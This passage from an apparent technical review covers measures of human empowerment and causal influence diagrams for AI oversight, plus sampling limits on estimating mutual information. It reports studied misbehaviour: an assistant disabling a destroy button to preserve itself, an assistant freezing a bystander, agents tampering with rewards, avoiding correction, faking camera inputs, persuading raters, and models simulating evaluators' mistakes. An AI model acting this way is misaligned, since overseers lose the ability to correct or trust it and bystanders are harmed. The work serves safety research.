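Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 one-step situations to see how far the measures agree without such traps. In each, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and she always took the action most likely to achieve her own goal.

The inequalities held in every situation. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274. An observer began with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty about her goal. Of this, 1.69 bits remained because the outcomes were noisy, and 0.14 bits because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

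The situations came in groups of 50. The same situation was best by both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of groups, and by both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are closely related here, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. An assistant that maximised empowerment would still often choose a different situation from one that maximised revelation. The simulation also contained no useless outcomes or swapped goals, so it does not measure how often those problems occur in practice.

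### A floor from interaction logs

A log cannot supply the capabilities needed for B, because they include goals the person was not pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor, which uses two averages and allows goals to overlap. P is the share of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing. K is the average number of listed goals that an interaction satisfied, intended or not. If all N goals are equally common:

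Revelation ≥ P log₂[P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)]

The floor is the relative entropy between the success rate for the pursued goal and the success rate for a goal picked at random. With four goals, a 90% success rate for the pursued goal and an average of one satisfied goal per interaction, the floor is 1.37 bits. If interactions satisfied 3.6 of the four goals on average, a random goal would also succeed 90% of the time, and the floor would be 0.

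Each interaction in the log needs one label for which listed goals it satisfied and another for which goal the person was pursuing. Software can supply the first label if developers define the goals precisely. The second requires asking the person or inferring her goal, which is the difficulty that empowerment was supposed to avoid. The result also depends on the list of goals and on how the developer divides the log into interactions.

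A high floor can mean that people do worse than chance, because relative entropy is positive whichever success rate is higher. For the working two-goal interface, P and K are both 0.9, and the floor is 0.65 bits. For the swapped interface, which never delivers what anyone wants, P is 0 and K is still 0.9, so the floor is higher, at 0.86 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the sign of P − K/N shows whether people do better or worse than chance, so a developer should always report it with the floor. They also advise against using the floor as a training signal, because the measurement becomes unreliable when the system is rewarded on it.

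### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also serve one person's goals while reducing someone else's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (an earlier version was called *When Empowerment Disempowers*). They built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids in which a user and a bystander walk towards their own goals while an assistant moves boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help her reach her goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random 5×5 layouts.

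| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could not pull boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander to stop it from interfering with the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do so, because it already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it estimated the user's empowerment.

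These figures use a random assistant as the baseline, so they do not show how often a bystander would be better off with no assistant. A random assistant may free a trapped bystander by accident, which raises the baseline. In the last row it may also freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline and could partly explain the 27%.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment in 106 further layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly.

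### Individual power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham propose that an assistant should promote the power of everyone it affects, with extra weight on those who have least. They combine individual power across people as follows:

Aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

Here ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so aggregate power is 0. If one rises to 3 bits and the other falls to 0, the sum of their power rises from 2 to 3, but aggregate power falls to −0.17. While the second person stays at 0 bits, no further gain for the first could bring aggregate power back to 0.

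Heitzig and Potham derive how such an assistant would behave in simple models, but have not yet tested these predictions. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose less accurately from a long menu. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, in case the person had made a mistake. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. An overseer may reasonably object to losing that button, whatever the effect on aggregate power.

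The calculation depends on a model of how each person would act in pursuit of each goal. With the swapped interface, the user's capability for each goal is 0.9 under a model in which she knows about the swap and so presses the other button, and 0 under a model in which she doesn't know. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of people, and so "wishful thinking" about how much power those people have.

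Individual power also depends on the list of goals. A person who can attain only one goal has 0 bits. If someone rewrites that goal as eight trivial variants she can choose between, she has 3 bits, although her situation is no better. Heitzig and Potham consider avoiding this choice of list by counting every possible state as a goal. In the switchboard example, however, the switchboard would again score higher than the open doors. Within three steps she could reach 64 different settings of the board, which gives 6 bits without discounting. With the doors open she could be in any of five places, which gives only 2.32 bits.

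### The overseer who approves everything

Suppose a system needs a rater's approval before acting on each output, and she approves every one. If a rejection would stop the action, her empowerment is 1 bit per output, but revelation is 0 because her verdicts do not depend on what she wants.

A rater who approves everything may still have her goals met. If the system gets 95% of its outputs right without her help, the log will record a 95% success rate, and she will appear well served even though the success didn't depend on her. Individual power can expose this problem because it also counts goals she is not pursuing now. If there are two possible goals and the system always serves the first, she would always attain the first and never the second. Her individual power is therefore 0 bits, but only if the model of her behaviour correctly predicts that she would approve everything whichever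 goal she had.

A log of good outputs cannot confirm that prediction, since a careful rater would also approve them all. A developer can test it by mixing in planted errors, which are outputs the developer knows to be wrong. Suppose one output in ten is a planted error and the rest are correct. A perfect rater's verdicts then carry 0.469 bits about which outputs are wrong. The verdicts carry 0.230 bits if the rater rejects 60% of the errors and nothing else, and 0 bits if the rater approves everything. Detecting a rater who approves everything takes few planted errors, since even a rater who caught only one error in ten would miss all of 30 planted errors just 4% of the time.

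The developer also needs to check, in a safe test environment, that a rejection has the intended effect. If the rater catches 60% of errors and the system corrects 90% of those she rejects, her oversight fixes 54% of all errors. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, and rare enough not to make her more careful than usual, or the test will overstate how many real errors she catches.

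## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives they reveal

An analyst can use a causal influence diagram to find out whether an agent can have an incentive to heed its overseer or to influence her. The answer is yes or no, whereas an information measure gives a number of bits. The analysis requires no data because it depends only on what the agent can see, what it can affect and what determines its reward.

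### The diagram and the model beneath it

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes belong to an agent. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. All other arrows stand for causal influence.

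Everitt and colleagues base the diagram on the structural model described earlier, in which each variable is a function of its parents and independent noise. Only the decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for turning what it observes into a choice, possibly at random. The policy completes the model, so an analyst can work out the effect of any intervention. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility.

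In the rater example, the model's answer A is the decision, the reward R is the utility, and the truth C and the rater's opinion H are chance nodes. The truth-following, deferential and noisily deferential models are three policies for the same diagram. Only the deferential policy is optimal, because it earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0.9.

### Reasons to heed a variable

A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can reach. A model that sees both the truth C and the opinion H can earn 1 by repeating the opinion. If it saw only C, its best option would be to answer C, which earns 0.9. Seeing the opinion is therefore worth 0.1. Seeing the truth as well adds nothing, since the model can earn 1 from the opinion alone.

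The same conclusion about C follows from the arrows, without any numbers. To test a variable, the analyst adds an arrow from it to the decision if there isn't one already, treats the decision and the agent's other observations as known, and checks whether any path still connects the variable to a utility that the decision can affect. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. A variable where two arrows on the path meet blocks it unless the analyst knows that variable or something downstream of it. With H and A known, every path from C to R is blocked, so C has no value of information. H has its own arrow into R, which nothing blocks.

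A variable has a response incentive when every optimal policy makes the decision respond causally to it. The analyst tests for this by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the test above, then looking for a directed path from the variable to the decision. In the rater example, this deletes the arrow from C to A but leaves the path from C through H to A. The truth therefore has a response incentive even though it has no value of information, and an optimal model responds to it only because the rater does.

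Everitt and colleagues use the same pattern to analyse fairness. In their example, a university trains a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender affects neither. Every optimal predictor then responds to race through the school, though seeing race directly would not improve its predictions. Hiding the school removes this response incentive but gives race value of information, so the predictor would use race if it gained access to it.

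Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on which variable the system responds to. Developers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, and they usually want it to respond to a rater who knows something it doesn't.

### Reasons to influence a variable

A variable has value of control if choosing how it behaves could raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. Formally, choosing means replacing the variable's function with any other function of the same parents and noise. The graph permits value of control if a directed path runs from the variable to a utility node after the same deletions as before.

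Value of control doesn't depend on whether the agent has any means of control, so an analysis based on it overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from controlling its opponent's decision to resign, even if nothing it did could make the opponent resign.

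An instrumental control incentive also requires that the decision can affect the variable. Suppose the agent makes its usual decision, but the variable X takes the value it would have had after some other decision d. Write U(X_d) for the resulting utility. X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some d for which:

E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

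In other words, the decision affects utility through X. This is possible exactly when the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four graphical tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. If a test rules out an incentive, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph can produce it, and if the test permits the incentive, at least one choice does.

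### Four versions of the rater's diagram

Changing what the model sees, or what the reward compares its answer with, changes its incentives regarding the rater's opinion:

| Reward for matching | Model sees | Value of seeing H | Response incentive on H | Value of controlling H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion H | C and H | 0.1 | Yes | 0 |
| Opinion H | C only | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
| Truth C | C and H | 0 | No | 0 |
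| Truth C | H only | 0.4 | Yes | 0.1 |

The first row is the original example. The graph permits value of control over the opinion, because an arrow runs from the opinion to the reward, but the model can already earn the maximum of 1 and would gain nothing from controlling it. In the second row, hiding the opinion removes the response incentive. The model would still gain 0.1 from seeing the opinion, or from making the rater always right.

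When the reward depends on the truth, all three incentives vanish if the model can see the truth. If it cannot, the rater's opinion is useful evidence, and an optimal model repeats it. A response incentive on an overseer's opinion therefore does not show that the reward is flawed, because the same dependence can come from a reward for pleasing the overseer or from a reward for accuracy given to a model that knows less than the overseer does.

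The model has no instrumental control incentive on the rater's opinion in any row, because she forms it before the model answers. The incentive arises in a variant where the model sees only C and can attach an argument to its answer. If the answer differs from the rater's opinion, the argument makes her switch to the model's answer half the time. The reward compares the answer with her final opinion.

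The model's best answer is still C, which earns 0.9 without the argument and 0.95 with it, because the argument persuades half of the 10% of raters who disagreed. A path now runs from the message through the final opinion to the reward, and the model gains 0.05 by using it.

A developer could remove this incentive in two ways without making the rater harder to persuade. The first is to reward agreement with C, in which case no arrow runs from the rater's final opinion to the reward. If nobody knows C, the developer could record the rater's opinion before she reads the argument and reward agreement with that. Everitt and colleagues propose something similar for a system that recommends posts. Rewarding the system for real clicks gives it a reason to change users' opinions so that they click more predictably. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts, provided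 that the model predicts what users with their original opinions would have clicked. If the model's training data already reflected the system's influence, rewarding predicted clicks would again reward manipulation.

### Tampering with the reward

Developers usually update a reward function with feedback, and the agent may be able to influence the feedback or the function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse this problem for agents that act over many steps. It distinguishes the reward function the user intends from the one the agent's computer currently runs.

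Their running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change how much reward it gets for each rock and each diamond.

A standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the reward function running at that step. Its actions can affect both S_t and Θ_t, so one causal path from action to reward goes through the reward function. The agent's best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

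One remedy is to have the agent at step k evaluate all future states with its current reward function, so that it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward. But a later reward function can still determine the agent's later actions, which affect the states being evaluated. An agent that takes this into account when planning has an incentive to keep its reward function from changing. Having the agent plan as though it will keep using its current reward function can remove this incentive too.

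Another approach makes the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence. In direct learning, the agent maximises the reward function that the user intends, and treats the user's feedback only as evidence about it. In the counterfactual design, the agent predicts which reward function would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that. With a human rater, the system would predict the verdicts she would have given if it had never tried to persuade her.

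| Design | Arrow removed | Best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Current function, planning for changes | Later function to reward | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Also later function to later actions | Accepts correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | Feedback to reward | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Actual function to reward | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

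The agent that ignores changes follows its route without avoiding the user or seeking her out. Whether a real system ignores changes may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the agent will take the best known action next, may naturally ignore them. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may instead plan for changes.

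These results also assume that certain other arrows are absent from the diagram. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on states and not on later versions of the reward function. The first condition fails if other agents can inspect the reward function, and the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. In direct learning, the feedback must likewise affect the world only through the agent's actions. A rater's verdict may not meet this condition, for instance if her employer uses it to decide whether to keep the system in service.

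Direct learning and the counterfactual design leave the agent with a reason to make feedback more informative. The agent could do this by asking a useful question, but also by interrogating the user by force. Direct learning also requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

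An agent can also falsify the information that goes into its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can attach fake diamonds to its own camera image. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on the whole history of actions and observations could prevent this without removing any arrow from the diagram, as long as some fixed policy reliably does the task. The reward could be given only for following that policy, but then the developer could simply have programmed the policy. A more practical proposal computes the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. If the agent also ignores future changes to the model that produces those beliefs, it has no incentive to corrupt them. The reward function must still interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward for misinterpreted beliefs.

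### Ignoring one causal path

A developer may want a system to take account of a person's opinions without giving it a reason to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call variables like these opinions delicate. It is hard to specify a reward for them, and an agent that tries to influence them can easily do harm. They propose rewarding an action only for the effects that do not pass through the delicate variable.

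To score an action a, the developer chooses a default action ā and works out what the delicate variable Z would have been after ā. The score is the utility that a would produce with Z at that value:

Score of a = U(a, Z_ā)

This breaks every path from the action through Z to the score. The action itself still has its real effect on Z.

Suppose attaching the argument in the rater example lowers the model's score by 0.02. Under the ordinary reward, arguing scores 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 and answering without an argument scores 0.90, so the model argues. With her final opinion as the delicate variable and silence as the default, arguing scores only 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so the model does not argue. If arguing did not lower the score, both choices would score 0.90, and the objective would give the model no reason to avoid arguing.

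Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small game where an agent tries to reach an ice cream. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person never moves. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

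Their other experiment simulated content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more loyal and so returned more often. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since good service should build loyalty. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have evolved: keeping them fixed, simulating random recommendations, and assuming that each user's favourite topic grew slightly more popular.

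All three reduced but did not eliminate the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps, without meaningfully harming accuracy or changing the growth in loyalty. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew fonder of anything they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed each user the same topics repeatedly.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that it suffers little harm when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a hammer. They note Armstrong and Gorman's related objection that an agent might systematically influence a variable that shares mutual information with its utility, even without an incentive to do so. Stability is hard to prove, and a rater's beliefs seem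 unlikely to be stable if she tends to believe whatever she reads most often.

The score is also difficult to estimate, because an action may change some ordinary part of the state that then affects the reward both directly and through the delicate variable. To keep one effect and discard the other, the developer would need to know what happens when that part of the state has two different values at once, which no experiment can arrange. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify these effects without further assumptions, although a simulator can compute them. Even inaccurate estimates remove the incentive, provided that the value used for Z does not depend on the agent's action.

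### Reporting the truth or the evaluator's belief

An overseer may need to ask a system about something she cannot check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study whether training on feedback can make the system's answers honest. An answer is honest if it reports the value the system considers most likely. They worry that training could instead produce an evaluation simulator, which reports what the evaluator would believe.

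In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and developers train a system on the labels. The system earns the same reward for predicting whether code is correct as for predicting what the engineer would say, as long as she makes no mistakes. The two predictions differ when the code contains bugs too subtle for her to find.

Friedl and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all the changes in circumstances they consider will be an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system sees, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

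In the rater example, whether the model can learn the rater's mistakes depends on its inputs. If the only input is C, the model's best prediction of her opinion is C, so her mistakes are noise and the truth is the optimal answer. If H is also an input, the model can predict when she is wrong, and the optimal policy is to repeat her mistake.

This result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, under two conditions. The best policy must depend on the circumstances, and the decision must not affect anything else that affects the utility. The second condition excludes persuasion, in which a system's arguments change the evaluator's mind before she gives her verdict.

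The impossibility result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method treats all systems that perform optimally in training alike, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares a utility that rewards the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies in training, so a system that pursues agreement performs perfectly there but repeats the evaluator's mistakes elsewhere. This is the failure of positivity described earlier, because the truth-following model and the deferential one fit the data equally well when the evaluator is always right.

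The theorem establishes that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, since a method that may produce any optimal system may produce a simulator. The theorem does not cover methods that favour honest systems for some other reason, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback based on a system's internal workings. They also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. If the system thinks in terms that have no human equivalent, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

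### Different diagrams for the same records

Every conclusion so far depends on drawing the arrows correctly, and records of behaviour may not be enough to determine them. Everitt and colleagues give two pairs of diagrams. The diagrams in each pair have the same joint distribution under every policy but imply different incentives.

In one pair, the only difference is an arrow from a variable X to the utility U. Suppose the decision is whether a system checks its work, which costs it 1. X is the rater's approval, worth 1, which she gives exactly when the system has checked. U is the approval minus the cost, so it is always 0:

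| Decision | Approval X | Cost | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Don't check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A diagram without the arrow from X to U, in which U is fixed at 0, fits these records perfectly. But in the true diagram, a system that could get approval without checking would gain 1. Approval therefore has both value of control and an instrumental control incentive in the true diagram, but neither in the diagram without the arrow.

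The other pair differs in the direction of the arrow between the truth, C, and the rater's opinion, H. Suppose the model sees only the opinion and earns reward for repeating it. If the arrow runs from C to H, changing the truth would change the opinion and therefore the answer, so the truth has a response incentive. If the arrow runs from H to C, the rater could form her opinion by tossing a coin, and C could match it nine times in ten. The joint distribution would be the same, but changing C would no longer affect anything the model sees, so C would have no response incentive.

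Everitt and colleagues reply that the arrows often follow from the developers' own choices. This is a good defence for arrows into the reward, since whoever wrote the reward program knows whether it uses the rater's approval. It is weaker for arrows into the decision, because a system may infer a hidden opinion from the wording of a prompt. It doesn't help with arrows that run through people, because whether an argument changes a rater's mind depends on the rater, and finding out requires an experiment or one of the causal assumptions discussed earlier.

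When checking for instrumental control incentives, the developer can handle uncertainty about the diagram by including every doubtful arrow. Adding an arrow never removes a directed path, so if the larger diagram has no path from the decision through her opinion to the reward, the true diagram has none either. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagrams cannot easily represent causal relationships that change over time, as when a rater gradually comes to trust the system.

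### Systems that are not optimal

The definitions of response and instrumental control incentives refer to optimal policies, but a trained system's policy may not be optimal. The truth-following model ignores the rater's opinion even though the opinion has a response incentive, so an analyst who predicted the model's behaviour from the diagram would be wrong.

Carey and colleagues claim only that incentives imperfectly predict the behaviour of an agent smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues likewise expect these incentives to matter mainly for capable systems, although they doubt that a system must reason about causes to act on them. Trial and error can be enough to discover a kind of flattery that earns reward. Everitt and colleagues also argue that if a design gives an agent no incentive to tamper, this remains true however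 capable the agent becomes, whereas a capable agent might get around locks or encryption.

That argument assumes the system pursues the utility in the diagram. Friedl and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs optimally in training but competently pursues a different goal elsewhere. If a model has learned to seek the rater's approval for its own sake, removing approval from the reward diagram does not remove the model's reason to influence her. Everitt and colleagues accept this limit and analyse only the objective developers train a system on, not the goals it might acquire instead.

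### What a graph permits

An arrow means only that one variable may affect another. A diagram with an arrow from the model's argument to the rater's opinion also fits a rater who never changes her mind, in which case the model has nothing to gain by arguing. Everitt and colleagues therefore state that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but not that one is present.

Even when the incentive exists, the agent may not act on it. If including the argument carried a penalty of 0.10, the optimal policy would be to leave it out, because the argument would otherwise add only 0.05 to the reward. There would still be an instrumental control incentive on the final opinion, since the definition requires only that a change in that opinion would affect the reward, even if the penalty for producing the change is larger than the gain.

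The diagram also looks the same whether an argument sways half of the raters who disagree or one in a thousand. A measure of causal strength can distinguish these cases if someone can vary the argument and observe the response. Everitt and colleagues concede that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, but they see an advantage in conclusions that hold even when the quantities are unknown. This helps a developer choose between rewards. Testing a hundred arguments shows only how a rater responds to those hundred. If no path in the diagram runs from the system's actions through her opinion to its reward, the system has no incentive to look for other arguments that would sway her.

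## Errors in estimating information from samples

An analyst can draw a causal influence diagram without data, but needs data to calculate any measure in bits. The figures for the rater and her models used probabilities given in the example, but an analyst usually has only a limited set of records. An estimate from those records can be badly wrong even without a hidden confounder.

### Counting

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats the proportions in the records as the true probabilities and puts them into the formula for mutual information. It tends to show dependence where there is none. In an extreme case, suppose 100 raters each give a single score on a five-point scale. Each rater appears only once, so the rater's identity determines the recorded score. The estimated mutual information between rater and score therefore equals the entropy of the recorded scores, which can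 be as high as log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits even if every rater chose at random.

More ratings per person reduce the error but do not remove it. The estimate is 0 only if the proportions in the records match independence exactly. Even when the variables are independent, chance nearly always makes the estimate positive, and no negative estimates can offset this. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that even unbiased estimates of the probabilities give a biased estimate of mutual information, because the formula is not linear in them. They consider this bias to be usually a more serious problem than random scatter.

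For two independent variables with J and K possible values and N records, a standard first-order approximation is:

Bias ≈ (J − 1)(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 100 raters, five possible scores and 2,000 ratings, the approximate bias is 99 × 4 / (4,000 × 0.693) = 0.14 bits. The approximation leaves out smaller terms. If each rater gives 20 ratings and all five scores are equally likely, the exact average bias is 0.15 bits. An analyst could easily mistake this bias for evidence that the raters apply different standards. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 28,600 ratings.

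Shuffling the rater labels shows what estimates chance alone produces. The analyst reassigns the labels at random among the ratings and computes the estimate again. This breaks any real link between rater and score but keeps the number of ratings per rater and the overall mix of scores. Here, repeated shuffles mostly give estimates between 0.13 and 0.17 bits, so an estimate of 0.15 bits from the real labels is no evidence of dependence, while 0.30 bits would be strong evidence.

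Subtracting the shuffled average from the estimate is only a rough correction, because the bias is different when the variables depend on each other. Suppose each rater gives the same score every time, and 20 raters give each of the five scores. The plug-in estimate is then 2.32 bits, which is correct, and subtracting 0.15 bits would make it too low.

Counting can also miss a dependence altogether. The earlier rater answers 0 to one question in a hundred on average, so a sample of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing no 0 answers. The estimated dependence is then zero for the model that copies her.

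### Conditioning on a third variable

Conditional mutual information is harder to estimate because the analyst needs a separate table for each value of the third variable. Suppose the 2,000 ratings cover ten topics, so that each rater has only two ratings per topic. Even if the raters are all alike, the plug-in estimate of the dependence between rater and score, given the topic, is about 1.5 bits. Shuffling can still reveal this error if the analyst shuffles the labels within each topic.

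If the third variable is the exact text of the prompt, the estimate is too low instead. Nearly every prompt occurs only once, so nearly every table contains a single rating, which has no variation to explain. The estimate is therefore at or near 0 however much the raters differ, and shuffling within a prompt doesn't change it. The analyst can group similar prompts, but differences within a group may still affect both the opinion and the answer, so some of the shared dependence may remain, as it did with the faulty answer key.

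Another method takes the difference of two ordinary estimates:

I(A;H|C) = I(A;H,C) − I(A;C)

The two errors need not cancel. If the estimates are 3.0 and 2.8 bits and each could be off by 0.2 bits, the error range for the conditional value is −0.2 to 0.6 bits, although the true value cannot be negative.

### Estimators for measurements and text

Counting fails for continuous measurements and for text, where values seldom repeat. Researchers use three families of estimator instead.

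Nearest-neighbour estimators calculate mutual information from the distances between records. For each record, the analyst finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting records as near only if they have similar values of both X and Y. The analyst then counts the records within that distance on X alone, n_x, and on Y alone, n_y. The mutual information is roughly the average of log₂[kN/(n_x n_y)], where N is the number of records. With 1,000 records and k = 5, counts of about 71 on each variable give 0 bits, because about five records (7.1% of 7.1% of 1,000) would be close on both variables if X and Y were independent. If only 20 records are close on each variable, the estimate rises to log₂ 12.5 = 3.6 bits.

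This assumes that the probability density hardly changes between a record and its neighbours, so the neighbours must be close. Abdelaleem and colleagues explain why having such close neighbours becomes impossible with many dimensions. If the density has details a tenth as wide as the range of each variable, two dimensions require many more than 10² records, and ten dimensions require many more than 10¹⁰. They find that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions. An embedding, the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, may have thousands of dimensions.

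Variational estimators train a neural network, called a critic, to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. A true pair might be a rater's comment and the answer that followed it, while a mismatched pair combines the comment with an answer from another conversation. The critic assigns each pair a score T. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan then gives a lower bound in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits:

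I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

For the noisily deferential model, a critic that scores 1 when the answer matches the opinion and 0 otherwise gives a bound of 0.9 − ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.28 nats, or 0.404 bits. The best critic scores each pair by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among true pairs to its frequency among mismatched pairs. This score is ln 1.8 when the answer matches the opinion and ln 0.2 when it doesn't, and the bound then reaches the true value of 0.531 bits. The MINE estimator trains a network to raise this bound. Its accuracy depends on training finding a good critic and on the sample containing enough of the mismatched pairs that matter to the second average.

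InfoNCE trains a critic to identify which of K answers belongs to a given comment. EELMA's scoring functions similarly learn to identify the true later observation among others. Picking one answer out of K conveys at most log₂ K bits, so with 16 samples an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed 4 bits.

InfoNCE can underestimate information even when the true value is within that ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) derive a tighter limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can give at most 1.19 bits with four samples and 1.93 with 64. If it is 4 bits, InfoNCE can give at most 3.05 bits with 16 samples. Their remedy, InfoNCE-anchor, adds test questions in which none of the answers belongs to the comment. The critic then learns how much more common each pair is among true pairs than among random ones, instead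 of only ranking the options. In tests on normally distributed data, images of digits and embeddings of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits, its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the other estimators they tried.

Generative estimators model the probabilities themselves. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proposes training one model to predict Y alone and another to predict Y from X. If the first needs 50 bits on average to encode an answer and the second needs 47, the estimate is 3 bits. The estimate is too high if the first model is poor and too low if the second is, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Other generative estimators assume a simple form for the dependence, such as a normal distribution after the variables have been transformed. MINDE avoids that assumption by training a network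 to remove noise from X, with and without access to Y, and measuring how much Y helps, but it needs enough data to learn the distribution well.

### How much a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on the lower bounds that any method can guarantee with high confidence if it is distribution-free, meaning that it assumes nothing about the data.

A developer who draws 1,000 mismatched pairs and finds none that looks like a true pair may conclude that the two kinds are very different, and so overestimate the mutual information. Suppose one mismatched pair in a thousand is indistinguishable from a true one. A sample of 1,000 would still contain no such pair 37% of the time. The relative entropy between true and mismatched pairs would then be at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because every true pair turns up among the mismatched ones at least a thousandth as often. A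 method that certified more than 10 bits whenever no sampled pair looked true would therefore be wrong 37% of the time in this case, which is far too often.

With N samples, the same argument shows that one can certify at most log₂ N bits. Certifying 40 bits therefore takes 2⁴⁰ samples, about 1.1 trillion. McAllester and Stratos prove that this limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution of true pairs exactly and samples only the mismatched ones. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit for someone who has samples of both.

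The figure of a trillion applies to methods that treat the mismatched pairs as a separate unknown distribution, as critics do. For an arbitrary method that starts from N recorded pairs, McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats. Under this limit, certifying 40 bits requires at least about 86,000 pairs, but the limit does not show that any method could do it with that many. The limit is looser because an analyst can also look for repeated values, and N records can be compared two at a time in about N²/2 ways. The required sample still grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 1.4 for each extra bit.

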